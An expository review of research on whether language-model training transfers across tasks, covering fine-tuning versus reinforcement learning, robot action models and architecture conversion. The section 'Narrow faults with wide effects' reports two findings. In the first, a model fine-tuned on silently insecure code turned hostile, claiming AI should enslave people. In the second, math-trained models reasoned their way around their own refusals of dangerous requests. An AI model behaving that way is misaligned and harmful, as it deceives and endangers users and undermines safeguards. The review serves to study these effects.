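But the benchmark's designers attribute the reasoning to the model and only the knowledge to the document. Interpreting a law is a familiar task, even when the law is new and the country is fictional. Lampinen and colleagues tested something a little closer to a new skill with "derivatoids", an invented procedure for transforming expressions. After seeing some combinations of its rules, the model could partly apply others, and it did so better when the examples were in the prompt than when it was fine-tuned on them. But the procedure resembles taking a derivative, which appears many times in the training data of every large language model. A stronger counter-example would need a way of reasoning that pre-training does not contain. Puzzle collections such as ARC are attempts to get close to this, but it is hard to be sure that any task a person can invent meets that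 condition.

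## What training on one task does to performance on others

The insurer might use one model to sort letters and draft the replies. Further training on sorting could make the replies better or worse, or have no effect on them. Developers face the same uncertainty on a larger scale when they train models heavily on mathematics and code, where a program can check the answers, and hope for gains on other tasks. If those gains are real, every skill a model acquires lowers the adaptation cost of others. If they aren't, developers must train models for each task separately, and Hanson's comparison of large AI systems with firms becomes more convincing.

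### A fair test of transfer

In the basic experiment, researchers train a copy of a base model on one field, then test both the copy and the original on fields the training left out. To compare two training methods, they apply each to its own copy, using the same problems and preferably the same amount of computation. A copy trained on something unrelated is a good extra control, because almost any further training can teach a base model to finish its answers and put them where the scoring program reads them.

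In *Rethinking "RL Generalizes, SFT Memorizes"*, Hou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, on mathematics problems. Its average score on twelve tests outside mathematics rose from 33.8 to 43.8, but three of the tests accounted for about eight of those ten points. On one of the three, a multiple-choice exam called MMLU-Pro, the model scored only 9.2% before this training. Most questions have ten options, so guessing would score about 10%. A model that does worse than guessing is probably failing to give readable answers, and learning to give them is a very modest kind of transfer.

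Contamination can distort these experiments too. *Reasoning or Memorization?* avoids it with a program that generates new arithmetic problems of any length, though arithmetic is only a small part of mathematics. Many of the experiments also use Qwen models, which had already been pre-trained with a focus on mathematics.

Papers can report different scores for the same model even before the training they study. *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 60.4% for Qwen3-14B-Base on the mathematics test MATH500, while *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports 77.8%. This difference is larger than many of the effects these researchers are looking for, so comparisons within one paper are much more reliable than comparisons between papers.

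### Cards, street directions and mathematics

In *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, Chu, Zhai and colleagues (2025) compared ordinary supervised fine-tuning (SFT) with reinforcement learning (RL) by testing models on variants of the task they were trained on. They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B, which accepts text and images. In one task, the model had to combine the numbers on four playing cards to make 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, where the prompt stated the new rule. In the other task, the model followed walking directions through a city. It learned to answer with compass directions, but the test required "left" and "right".

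They also changed only what the model saw. In one experiment, they trained it on black cards and tested it on red ones. In another, they trained it on routes in New York and tested it on routes in cities around the world.

| Test | Starting model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New card values, cards as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| New card values, cards as pictures | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
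| Left and right, landmarks as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Left and right, street images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |
| Red cards | 23.6% | 13.7% | 41.2% |
| Cities around the world | 16.7% | 11.1% | 77.8% |

The fall from 80.8% to 1.3% probably happened because the model kept answering "north" when the test required "left", not because it had lost its sense of direction. The gains from reinforcement learning on new card values are small, at 3 to 3.5 points. All these tests closely resemble the training task, so they can't show whether training on cards improves performance in chemistry.

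Reinforcement learning worked only after the model had gone through some fine-tuning. Without it, the model's answers rambled so much that the scoring program could not use them. Reinforcement learning also failed to restore the performance of a model that had been fine-tuned too much. Part of its advantage seems to have come from practice at correcting mistakes. When the model could revise its answer over ten rounds of checking, its score on the new card values rose by 6 points, compared with half a point with one round and the same total computation.

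Huan and colleagues tested transfer to less similar tasks. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems. One copy learned from a larger model's worked solutions, and another was trained by reinforcement learning using only the correct answers.

| Average score | Base model | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
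| Other reasoning, such as science, code and planning | 30.2 | 45.3 | 51.0 |
| Tasks that need little reasoning, such as conversation and following instructions | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

(The table has 51.0 where the paper prints 60.0, because the four scores behind that figure average 51.0.) Both copies improved at other reasoning. They differed most in the last row, where fine-tuning more than halved the average. On a test of following instructions, the fine-tuned copy fell from 69.2% to 42.3%, which would matter a great deal to an insurer that wants replies in a house style.

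To compare many models at once, Huan and colleagues defined a *transferability index*. For a group $g$ of tests, they average the relative gains,

$$\Delta R_g = \frac{1}{|B_g|} \sum_{b \in B_g} \frac{R_b^{\text{model}} - R_b^{\text{base}}}{R_b^{\text{base}}},$$

where $B_g$ is the set of tests and $R_b$ the score on test $b$. The index is $100 \times \Delta R_g / \Delta R_{\text{math}}$. Among more than 20 publicly available models, those trained with reinforcement learning consistently had higher values than fine-tuned ones.

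The sign of the index is useful, but its size can mislead. The model trained with reinforcement learning scored 79.6 on other reasoning tasks, mostly because of one planning test. The base model scored 10.7% on that test and the trained one 65.4%, a relative gain of over 500%. Without it, the index would be about 15. A second fine-tuned copy, which learned from solutions without extended reasoning, scored 741.5. The index divides gains elsewhere by the gain in mathematics, and this copy had hardly improved at mathematics.

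### What better data does for fine-tuning

Ren and colleagues first reproduced the unfavourable result for fine-tuning. They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 20,480 mathematics problems with long worked solutions. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but worse at following instructions. They then continued for eight passes, and scores on several other tests dipped, recovered and ended above the base model's. Scores rose from 37.5% to 55.1% on code, from 44.1% to 63.3% on graduate-level science, and from 64.2% to 68.9% on instruction following. When scores were lowest, the model wrote very long answers that kept exploring unproductive paths. Later, its answers were shorter and better.

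Earlier researchers may therefore have stopped training too soon. Repetition also helped more than variety when the number of training steps was fixed. Eight passes over 2,500 problems gave 59.9% on the science test, while one pass over 20,000 gave 46.8%. This is encouraging for a firm with little data, as long as it has good worked solutions.

The quality of the solutions mattered a lot. Training on poorer mathematics solutions lowered the code score from 37.5% to 20.4%. By contrast, training on worked solutions to Countdown, a toy arithmetic game, raised the MATH500 score from 77.8% to 91.5% and the science score to 53.0%. Countdown contains no science, so Ren and colleagues suggest that the model picked up habits such as checking its work and backtracking. Smaller models trained on the same kind of data gained little or got worse. They seemed to copy the length of the solutions without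 the habits.

Hou and colleagues found that earlier comparisons were also unfair because reinforcement learning had eight attempts at each problem to learn from, while fine-tuning usually had one correct solution. They raised the fine-tuning set from about 15,000 solutions to 39,000, matching the number of correct attempts in reinforcement learning, and most of the gap in general reasoning disappeared. When they added 98,000 wrong attempts, the gap closed. Many of the wrong attempts may contain correct steps to learn from. The larger sets also covered more of the rarer ways to solve a problem, which Hou and colleagues think helped on unfamiliar questions.

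Fine-tuning on a mixture of solutions did better than reinforcement learning, but 90% of those solutions came from a model already trained with reinforcement learning. The result is useful to a firm that can copy solutions from such a model, though it doesn't show that fine-tuning can replace reinforcement learning altogether, since someone still had to do the reinforcement learning first.

*Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* (2025) also attributes many of the reported failures of fine-tuning to restricted data. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes a case in which newer methods seemed to beat fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning, until researchers fixed bugs in the training software and found that fine-tuning followed by reinforcement learning performed best. The claim that fine-tuning memorises and reinforcement learning generalises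 is too strong, although reinforcement learning does seem to need less care over the data.

### How far the gains from reinforcement learning reach

The best evidence for wide transfer comes from *Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained copies of Qwen3-4B-Base on 5,000 prompts each, using the same algorithm and varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. A program checked the answers in mathematics, while conversational answers were scored by a *reward model*, which another group had trained to predict which answers people prefer.

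| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Code (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 58.5% | 4.3% |
| Fine-tuning on mathematics | 65.8% | 62.2% | 5.2% |
| Reinforcement learning on mathematics | 79.8% | 82.9% | 29.9% |
| Reinforcement learning on conversation | 79.2% | 82.3% | 61.2% |

Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did, although the reward model had no correct answers to compare against. Training on mathematics improved coding by 24 points, even though the prompts contained almost no programming. It improved conversation much less than training on conversation did, perhaps because a program that checks final answers doesn't reward tact or clarity.

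These gains look more like the elicitation of existing abilities that Wang and colleagues saw after training on a single problem than like new knowledge, since a thousand conversation prompts were enough for most of the improvement in mathematics and code. Some of the code gain may also come from better presentation of answers. The larger Qwen3-8B-Base scored only 32.9% on the code test before training, well below the smaller model from the same family, and between 84.8% and 90.2% afterwards. The larger model is unlikely to have been that much worse at programming. The mathematics gain, at least, seems real. When Yin and colleagues sorted the mathematics errors, they found that bad formatting affected only 1.8% of the base model's answers, and that reasoning errors fell from 26.6% to around 20%.

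Agents can also improve on kinds of tasks they weren't trained on. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) sorts exercises for agents that use a computer's command line into eight categories. Reinforcement learning on about 800 exercises from just two of them, debugging and system administration, improved performance on untrained categories such as data handling and numerical work.

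Transfer is often stronger in one direction than in the other. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) compares twelve pairs of fields, using statistical bounds on performance instead of raw scores. Training on one field improved performance on the other in nine pairs. Mathematics helped every other field, by as much as 25.9 points, while training on database queries lowered mathematics performance by 4 points. *Learning Generative Selection for Best-of-N* (2026) studies models that learn to pick the best of several answers. Training on mathematics improved the choice of code, but training on code did little for mathematics, possibly because the software tests used to check code sometimes pass faulty programs.

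How similar two tasks look is a poor guide to whether training on one will help with the other. In *Paying Less Generalization Tax* (2026), agents trained on Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes on a grid, did better in a simulated science laboratory than agents trained on household chores in a more realistic setting. The paper recommends training environments that require planning and have a lot of information to keep track of. An insurer could therefore gain more by training an agent with an abstract exercise in applying nested rules than with a realistic mailroom where every letter is easy.

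In *Not All Reasoning Generalizes*, Pang and Wang (2026) describe a skill that a model learned properly and then stopped using. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct the code of a function and one of its outputs, and asked for several inputs that would produce that output. For example, if a function replaces each digit with its remainder after division by 5, the output 31 could come from 31, 36, 81 or 86. A model can find these by *derivation*, working backwards one digit at a time (3 must come from 3 or 8, and 1 from 1 or 6), or by *enumeration*, guessing whole strings and checking them.

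A six-digit string has a million possible values, and a ten-digit string has ten billion. Pang and Wang compare guessing with derivation by the information each step provides. In this example, a step of derivation cuts the possibilities for a digit from ten to two, which provides $\log_2 5 \approx 2.3$ bits. A wrong guess at a six-digit string rules out one candidate in a million, which provides about 0.0000014 bits.

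After reinforcement learning, the model solved about 90% of problems with functions it hadn't seen when the problems were about as hard as those in training, and it used derivation 85% of the time. On three of the four harder sets, it used derivation less than half the time, and it often kept guessing until it ran out of space. On functions whose inputs and outputs differ in length, its accuracy was 6%. Neither of the usual explanations, inability or a reward for shortcuts, fits these results, because the base model was evidently capable of the right method and the training had rewarded honest work.

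Pang and Wang then mixed in an equal number of problems with only one answer. These were less like the final test, which asked for several answers, but they made each backward step more certain. The share of derivation on the harder problems nearly doubled, and accuracy rose considerably. The failure therefore depended partly on which other problems the model trained on.

Other studies found outright losses. *Breaking Barriers* (2025) measures a model every 100 steps during reinforcement learning on mathematics. Its gains on mathematics grew while its performance in other fields stayed below the starting level, and the gap widened until the model had seen the whole dataset once. At the first measurement, mathematics had risen by 1.74 points and the other fields had fallen by only 0.31. *Gym-V* (2026), a collection of visual tasks, provides a clearer case. Training on a game about crossing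 a frozen lake hurt performance at 2048, a game about merging numbered tiles, because the model carried over a short-sighted strategy that was wrong for 2048. *Gym-V* measures the breadth of transfer by adding up the improvements and ignoring the losses, so training that gets a high value can still have harmed performance on some tasks.

The favourable studies mostly test abilities the base model already had, such as writing a short program, while the unfavourable ones more often test whether a strategy still works when the difficulty or the kind of game changes. Reinforcement learning in one field is therefore good evidence that a model will use its existing abilities more reliably in others, but much weaker evidence that it has a method it will keep using when tasks get harder.

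### Why training can erase other skills

A model uses the same parameters for many tasks. When the insurer fine-tunes its model to sort letters, each adjustment to those parameters reduces sorting errors, but nothing in the training data penalises adjustments that make the model worse at writing replies. The simplest way to measure the resulting forgetting is to test the model on the other tasks before and after fine-tuning.

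A drop in scores doesn't reveal what changed, so Huan and colleagues also compared the models' predictions for each next token. If the trained model gives token $t$ the probability $P(t)$ and the base model gives it $Q(t)$, a standard measure of the difference is the *Kullback–Leibler divergence*,

$$D_{\text{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_t P(t) \log \frac{P(t)}{Q(t)},$$

which is zero when the two agree exactly. On prompts that test instruction following, the divergence from the base model was 0.019 after reinforcement learning and 0.283 for the copy fine-tuned on solutions without extended reasoning. In one example, a user wanted an email telling his boss that he was quitting. Reinforcement learning had changed the ranking of 14 tokens in the response. A fine-tuned model had changed 158, with many additions like "Wait" and "Alternatively" that belong in a mathematics solution.

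They also measured how far the models' internal activity had shifted, but this evidence is weaker than they suggest. On tasks that need little reasoning, the average shift was 36.9 after reinforcement learning and 38.2 after fine-tuning on long solutions. That small difference can hardly explain why the first model scored 53.2 on those tasks and the second scored 21.1.

Reinforcement learning probably forgets less because the model learns from its own attempts. Many versions also subtract a penalty, $\beta$ times the divergence from the original model, from the reward $r$. With that penalty, the best possible model gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ the probability

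$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)},$$

where $\pi_0$ is the original model and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose the original model gives one correct answer 30% of the time, another correct answer 10% of the time and a wrong answer 60% of the time. With a reward of 1 for correct answers and $\beta$ = 0.5, the new shares are about 62%, 21% and 17%. The wrong answer becomes rare, but the two correct ones keep their ratio of three to one, and an answer that the original model would never give stays at zero. Fine-tuning on somebody else's solutions has no such anchor and can push a model toward text it would hardly ever have written.

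Yin and colleagues used no penalty and still saw wide gains, so training a model on its own attempts may be enough to protect its performance on other tasks. Hou and colleagues found some support for this. They fine-tuned the same base model in the same way on two sets of solutions, one written by a version of that model trained with reinforcement learning and the other by Qwen3-14B, a larger and stronger model. On MMLU-Pro, the model scored 19.4% after training on the first set and 1.1% after training on the second. If a firm has to fine-tune, correct answers in the model's own style may do less damage than better-written ones from elsewhere.

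### Narrow faults with wide effects

Transfer can also spread unwanted behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code that contained a security flaw, without warning the user. When asked a selected set of questions unrelated to programming, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, including claims that AI should enslave people. The original model gave almost none.

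In a control experiment, the requests said that the insecure code was for a computer security class, and training on the same flawed answers did not produce the wider change. So the bad code alone did not cause it. The model seems to have learned something closer to a general willingness to harm the user, with the code as one example.

Ren and colleagues found a milder effect from training on ordinary mathematics. As their models improved at reasoning, they became more likely to comply with dangerous requests, sometimes after reasoning that the request was for educational purposes. The drop in safety was much smaller when the training solutions left out the long reasoning. Training on mathematics may teach models to look for ways around obstacles, including their own refusals.

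Both results are evidence of generality in the sense that a small amount of training changed behaviour across many tasks. They also mean an insurer can't judge a fine-tuned model by its sorting accuracy alone. If the 200 example replies used to train it were all evasive about what a policy covers, the model might learn to be evasive about other things too.

### Teaching a language model to move

Robots are a harder case because the web contains billions of sentences and pictures but very few records of the commands that move a robot's arm. Developers therefore start with a *vision-language model*, which accepts images and text and produces text, and train it to produce movements as well, which makes it a *vision-language-action model*. *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (Stulp, Bustamante and colleagues, 2026) reviews how this works and how it affects transfer.

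The most direct way to make a language model control a robot is to fine-tune it on demonstrations until its output tokens stand for movements instead of words. OpenVLA, an open model trained this way, produces seven tokens at a time. Three set how far the robot's hand moves, three set how it rotates, and one controls the gripper. This is a slow way to control an arm, and Stulp and colleagues say that such models transfer poorly in practice.

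FAST represents robot movement as tokens more efficiently by first compressing a whole stretch of movement, much as a compressed audio file stores sound as frequencies. Physical Intelligence, an American robotics company, used FAST to build $\pi_0$-FAST, the first model to learn a general set of skills from DROID, a large robot dataset, and follow plain-language instructions in new surroundings.

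The company's $\pi_0$ model adds a separate network, the *action expert*, that turns random noise into a smooth movement over several small steps, guided by the images and text the vision-language model has processed. This is faster, but training both parts together caused forgetting, and the model became worse at following instructions as the robot's movements improved. Freezing the vision-language model prevents this, but then it can't adapt to the robot. In the later models $\pi_{0.5}$-KI and $\pi_{0.6}$, developers let the action expert read from the vision-language model but stopped the expert's training from changing that model, which learned from compressed movement tokens instead. The robot could then learn new movements without getting worse at following instructions.

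### Unfamiliar homes and unfamiliar bodies

When $\pi_{0.5}$ is given the task of cleaning a bedroom, it first generates a smaller instruction, such as "pick up the pillow", and then generates the movement. Developers can train the two steps on different data, so web pages and human advice can improve the first step even though they contain no robot movements.

Physical Intelligence tested $\pi_{0.5}$ in homes that were not in its training data. The company had collected around 400 hours of recordings from mobile robots in about 100 homes. Performance improved as the company added homes to the training data, and with 104 locations the model did about as well as a version trained on data from the test homes. This is strong evidence of transfer between homes for the tested chores, but weaker evidence about new chores, since many of the training homes involved chores similar to those tested.

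Robot-control models transfer less easily to a new robot than to a new room. Adding data from several kinds of robot often improves performance on all of them, but Stulp and colleagues found little evidence of models that control an entirely new robot without further training. Two robots may need different joint angles to reach the same cup. One solution is to have the model specify where the hand should go and let conventional software calculate the angles. Another is to train a separate output network for each robot. Wrist-mounted cameras also help, probably because their view changes less between robots than the view from cameras elsewhere.

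Google DeepMind reported in 2025 that its Gemini Robotics model could learn new short tasks from as few as 100 demonstrations and adapt to new robot bodies with further training. A small firm could collect 100 demonstrations, but training the shared model takes far more data. According to Stulp and colleagues, early systems learned a single task from hundreds of demonstrations, while recent models for many tasks used almost 2,000 hours of human-operated robot data, and the popular vision-language-action models used tens of thousands of hours.

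Video of people could reduce that cost, because it is much easier to collect. Physical Intelligence reported in late 2025 that adding human video to a model's training roughly doubled its performance in situations that only the human video covered. The benefit appeared only after the model had trained on a wide variety of robots, scenes and tasks. Human hands differ from robot grippers in shape, speed and strength, so some of what people do has no direct equivalent for a robot.

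Reinforcement learning on robots shows a pattern also seen in language models. In *Reinforcement Learning Enables Scaling Generalist Robot Policy Improvement* (2026), training in simulation on a single task made a robot model worse with unfamiliar objects and at best slightly better in unfamiliar scenes. Training on more tasks turned the loss into a gain, but only with some training methods. Training with more objects helped most with new objects, and training in more scenes helped most in new scenes, but only more objects raised performance above the starting model on both.

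### The missing yardstick for robots

It is hard to say how general any of these robot models are. Stulp and colleagues argue that robotics lacks a clear way to measure transfer. Most benchmarks record whether a robot completes a fixed task, and few specify which objects, tasks and robots are for training and which are for testing. Competitions have pushed teams to build working systems, but usually under narrow rules that other laboratories can't easily reproduce.

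Pre-training makes it hard to tell whether a task is new to a robot, as it does with language models. A robot that picks up a strange-looking mug may never have touched one like it, but its vision-language model was probably trained on thousands of photographs of mugs. Success could come from recognising the mug, from a general skill at grasping handles, or from a demonstration with a very similar cup. A single success rate can't distinguish between these explanations, and nobody can list everything in a web-sized dataset.

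Stulp and colleagues recommend that developers document what their pre-training data covers and test the parts of a system separately before testing the whole. They also want benchmarks to report how well a system performs without new demonstrations, how much it improves as demonstrations are added, how much it loses of its old skills, and the resources it needs to adapt. Some groups have started on parts of this. One project changes a familiar task in controlled ways, such as by replacing an object or the background. In another, RoboArena, many laboratories run pairs of models on the same type of robot and pool the results. The laboratories don't have to agree on a fixed set of tasks, but this makes it harder to tell how new each task was to the models.

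## Experiments on changing a trained model's architecture

Physical Intelligence made its robot models partly by attaching a new network, the action expert, to a vision-language model. Developers also alter the structure of trained models to make them run more cheaply, read longer documents, accept pictures or write text in a different order. If a model keeps its knowledge through such a change, developers can adapt its structure to a task, much as they adapt its prompt or parameters, and use one expensive round of pre-training for more purposes.

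### Early alterations

Researchers who try out network designs usually train each one from scratch. Chen, Goodfellow and Shlens (2015), in *Net2Net*, avoided this by making a trained network wider or deeper through *function-preserving transformations*, which at first leave its outputs exactly as they were. Suppose one unit in a network produces the value $h$, and the next layer multiplies it by a weight $w$. An engineer can duplicate the unit and halve the weight on each copy, because

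$$\frac{w}{2}h + \frac{w}{2}h = wh.$$

To deepen the network, the engineer can insert a layer that initially passes its input through unchanged. The larger network starts with everything the smaller one had learned, and further training can put the new parts to use. (LoRA's correction starts at zero for the same reason.)

OpenAI relied on changing a trained model's architecture when it developed OpenAI Five, which played the video game Dota 2. According to *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), training lasted ten months, and the team changed the system too often to restart each time. It developed tools, which it called *surgery*, to resume training after a change with little loss of skill, and used them about once every two weeks. The finished system won 99.4% of more than 7,000 games against the public.

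Removing a part the model depends on is harder, because the replacement may be unable to reproduce the old outputs. Most of the recent work on conversion deals with one such case, replacing attention.

### Replacing attention step by step

In an attention layer, every token has a *query* $q$, a *key* $k$ and a *value* $v$, each a list of numbers. The layer compares the current token's query with the keys of all the tokens so far and averages their values, giving more weight to close matches. Leaving out a scaling factor, the output for token $t$ is

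$$o_t = \sum_{i \le t} \frac{\exp(q_t \cdot k_i)}{\sum_{j \le t} \exp(q_t \cdot k_j)}\, v_i.$$

A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 500,000 comparisons, and one of 10,000 tokens takes about 50 million, so the number of comparisons grows with the square of the length. The model must also keep every key and value in memory, in a *cache*.

*Linear attention* keeps a single table $S$ of fixed size instead, and updates it with each token:

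$$S_t = S_{t-1} + v_t k_t^\top, \qquad o_t = S_t q_t.$$

The work per token no longer depends on the length of the text. If keys and values have 128 numbers each, $S$ holds 16,384 numbers. The cache grows by 256 numbers per token, so it is as large as $S$ after 64 tokens and 500 times as large after 32,000.

The table saves memory by giving up exact recall. If all the keys are perpendicular and of length 1, multiplying $S$ by an old key returns exactly the value stored with it. But a 128-dimensional space has room for at most 128 perpendicular keys, so in a longer text the result starts to mix in other stored values. Newer designs such as Gated DeltaNet gradually fade old material and erase the value stored under a key before writing a new one. This helps, but a fixed-size table still can't hold every detail of a long claim file. Many developers therefore build *hybrid* models, which keep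 full attention in a few layers.

In *RADLADS*, Goldstein, Alcaide and colleagues (2025) remove full attention altogether. They copy a trained model and replace each attention layer in the copy, called the *student*, with a linear layer. The new layers also use queries, keys and values, so the researchers keep the original weights for these. But the original model has no settings for how fast the table should fade or how strongly to write to it, as Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) note in *Taylor-Calibrate*. If these settings start out poor, much of the student's later training is wasted on repairing them.

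Next, Goldstein and colleagues train each new layer to imitate the layer it replaces. Both receive the same input, and training reduces the squared distance between their outputs. This takes about 100 million tokens, in passages of only 512 tokens.

Small errors in individual layers can add up to a large one, so the third step trains the whole student by *distillation*. The student and the original model, now the *teacher*, process the same text, and training reduces the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions for each next token. The teacher's predictions provide much more information than the text alone because they give a probability for every possible token. This step uses 250 to 700 million tokens. Finally, the researchers fine-tune the student without the teacher on passages of about 16,000 tokens.

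They also tried skipping the layer-by-layer step, which left the student permanently worse, even with longer training. Training through LoRA adapters did the same, which suggests that replacing attention is a larger change than learning to sort letters. Starting the new layers from random values was worse than copying, but still gave what they call "surprisingly reasonable performance". They take this as a sign that most factual knowledge is in the layers between the attention layers, which would help explain why conversion works.

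### What converted models keep and lose

Goldstein and colleagues converted models using less than 0.005% of the tokens used in the original pre-training. They report that converting a 72-billion-parameter model costs less than $2,000. Their best converted 7-billion-parameter model scored 68.2% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 71.7% for the Qwen model it came from.

The student did much worse than the original at using long texts. On RULER, a test of finding and combining information in long inputs, it scored 16.5% at 16,000 tokens, while the original scored 69.7%. Even at 4,000 tokens it scored only 39.7%. A student made from a reasoning model gained little from reasoning for longer. Doubling the permitted length of its answers raised its mathematics score from 25.9% to 27.6%, and the original's from 41.4% to 59.9%. So this conversion saves the most computation on long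 texts, where the student has lost the most ability.

In *Jet-Nemotron*, Gu, Hu and colleagues at NVIDIA (2025) avoided this by keeping a few attention layers and training for far longer. Their 2-billion-parameter model keeps full attention in two of Qwen2.5-1.5B's 28 layers and limits attention to nearby tokens in two more. On average, it did better than the original in all six areas they tested, including long inputs.

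Gu and colleagues report that their converted model generates text 47 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B. This comparison overstates the benefit of the new architecture, because Qwen3-1.7B has a cache four times as large as that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model they converted. By their figures, the speed-up over Qwen2.5-1.5B is about twelvefold. They also trained the converted model on 350 billion tokens that included extra mathematics and code, which could have raised its scores regardless of its architecture. But when they trained the unconverted Qwen2.5-1.5B further on the same data, it still scored lower. Some of the remaining lead may come from size, since the converted model has about 2 billion parameters and the original has 1.5 billion.

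In *Priming* (2026), Chattopadhyay, Nunez and colleagues at Amazon ran a similar comparison on larger models. They replaced half the attention layers in Qwen3-32B and trained the converted model further. It averaged 63.0 on eight tests, against 59.2 for the original, but the unconverted model reached 64.1 with the same further training. The training therefore produced all of the gain, and conversion lowered the score by about one point, though the converted model needs roughly half the memory and generates long answers up to about twice as fast.

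Raje, Nayak and colleagues took a different approach to the loss of long-range ability.

*On-Policy Attention Linearization* (2026) traces the problem to distillation on fixed texts. During training, the student only reads text it didn't write, so it never has to recover from its own mistakes. In use, each mistake enters the table and affects everything that follows. If a student had a 0.1% chance of going astray at each token, it would finish a 1,000-token answer without going astray 37% of the time, and a 10,000-token answer almost never.

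They therefore added a stage in which the student writes its own text and the teacher supplies its predictions at every token. The passages start at 512 tokens and double in length whenever progress stalls, up to about 32,000 tokens. After 400 million tokens of this training, a student made from Qwen3-4B solved 33.3% of the problems from AIME 2024, a hard mathematics competition. Students given the same amount of training on fixed texts solved about 17%.

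After training on 3 billion tokens in total, the student kept 87% of its teacher's performance on commonsense questions and averaged 67.6% in mathematics, compared with the teacher's 81.1%. It matched the teacher at *needle-in-a-haystack* retrieval, which means finding planted facts in a long text, but this is less impressive than it looks because the training included similar artificial exercises. A second student, made from a model called MiMo, scored 100% on one retrieval test where its teacher scored 76.2%, probably because of those exercises.

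| Conversion | Full attention kept | Training tokens | Share of original pre-training | A score mostly kept (original in brackets) | A score that fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldstein and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | None | 0.35 to 0.7 billion | Under 0.005% | MMLU, 68.2 (71.7) | RULER at 16,000 tokens, 16.5 (69.7) |
| Gu and colleagues, Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 of 28 layers | 400 billion | About 2% | MMLU, 60.8 (59.5) | FDA, a retrieval test, 80.4 (82.8) |
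| Chattopadhyay and colleagues, Qwen3-8B | Half the layers | Under 150 billion | Under 0.5% | Average of eight tests, 56.8 (57.4) | BFCL v3, a test of calling software tools, 62.2 (65.8) |
| Raje and colleagues, Qwen3-4B | 9 of 36 layers | 3 billion | About 0.01% | Retrieval, 100.0 (99.9) | Mathematics average, 67.6 (81.1) |

(The originals in the third row had the same further training as the converted model.)

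A converted model can score well on one set of tests and poorly on another. *Hybrid Linear Attention Done Right* (Chen, Thai and colleagues, 2026) reports converting Qwen3 models with only 2.3 billion tokens and achieving performance comparable to the originals. When Raje and colleagues tested one of the converted models on mathematics, it averaged 6.4%, against 58.5% for its teacher. They were testing a rival to their own method, and some of the failures may come from a weakened ability to follow instructions. But the gap is too large for a buyer to rely on multiple-choice scores alone.

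### Experts, bytes and diffusion

Developers can also convert a *dense* model, which uses all its parameters for every token, into a *mixture of experts*. They make several copies of some layers and add a small network that sends each token to only a few of the copies. In *Sparse Upcycling*, Komatsuzaki, Puigcerver and colleagues (2022) found that the enlarged models clearly outperformed the originals after extra training that used about half the computation of the original pre-training. This is far more computation than replacing attention takes, but the aim was to improve the model rather than to match it.

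Another conversion changes the units of text that a model reads. A model that receives "claim" as a single token gets no direct information about its letters. In *Bolmo*, Minixhofer, Murray and colleagues (2025) used less than 1% of a typical pre-training budget to convert Olmo models to read *bytes*, the small units in which computers store characters. The converted models performed nearly as well as the originals on most tasks and better on questions about characters.

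A trained language model that writes from left to right can be converted into a diffusion model, which starts with blanks and fills them in over several rounds, in any order. In *Scaling Diffusion Language Models via Adaptation from Autoregressive Models*, Gong, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) converted GPT-2 and Llama models with up to 7 billion parameters, using fewer than 200 billion tokens. The converted models can fill a gap in the middle of a passage directly, using the words on both sides.

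### Automated search for better structures

In 2019, Drexler counted automated architecture search among the signs of progress. It was hardly practical for large language models then, since every candidate would have needed its own pre-training. Conversion greatly reduces the compute needed, because researchers can try each candidate inside an existing model.

Gu and colleagues gave every layer of a trained model both full and linear attention, then trained it, choosing randomly between the two at each step. A search program then compared combinations of the two. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, only two layers were critical for MMLU and a different two or three for retrieval, so the best structure depends on the task. *Distill-then-Replace* (2026) presents a method for turning a trained model into a hybrid for one particular task.

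Their breakdown also measures the benefit of better arrangement separately from the benefit of new parts. The last step adjusted sizes inside the layers, which also added parameters.

| Added at each step | MMLU | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| Starting hybrid | 52.8 | 26.5 |
| Search for which layers keep full attention | 55.8 | 31.2 |
| Best existing linear layer | 55.6 | 32.3 |
| New linear layer, designed by the researchers | 56.3 | 32.8 |
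| Search over sizes inside the layers | 58.1 | 34.9 |

Most of the improvement came from arranging and sizing known components. The new layer added less than a point on either test.

Chattopadhyay and colleagues independently confirmed that a few attention layers matter most, in models with 8 and 32 billion parameters. At 128,000 tokens, hybrids that kept those layers retained 82% of the original model's long-text performance, compared with 52% for hybrids that kept evenly spaced ones. Raje and colleagues got full retrieval from evenly spaced layers, but they tested only up to 32,000 tokens and trained their models for retrieval.

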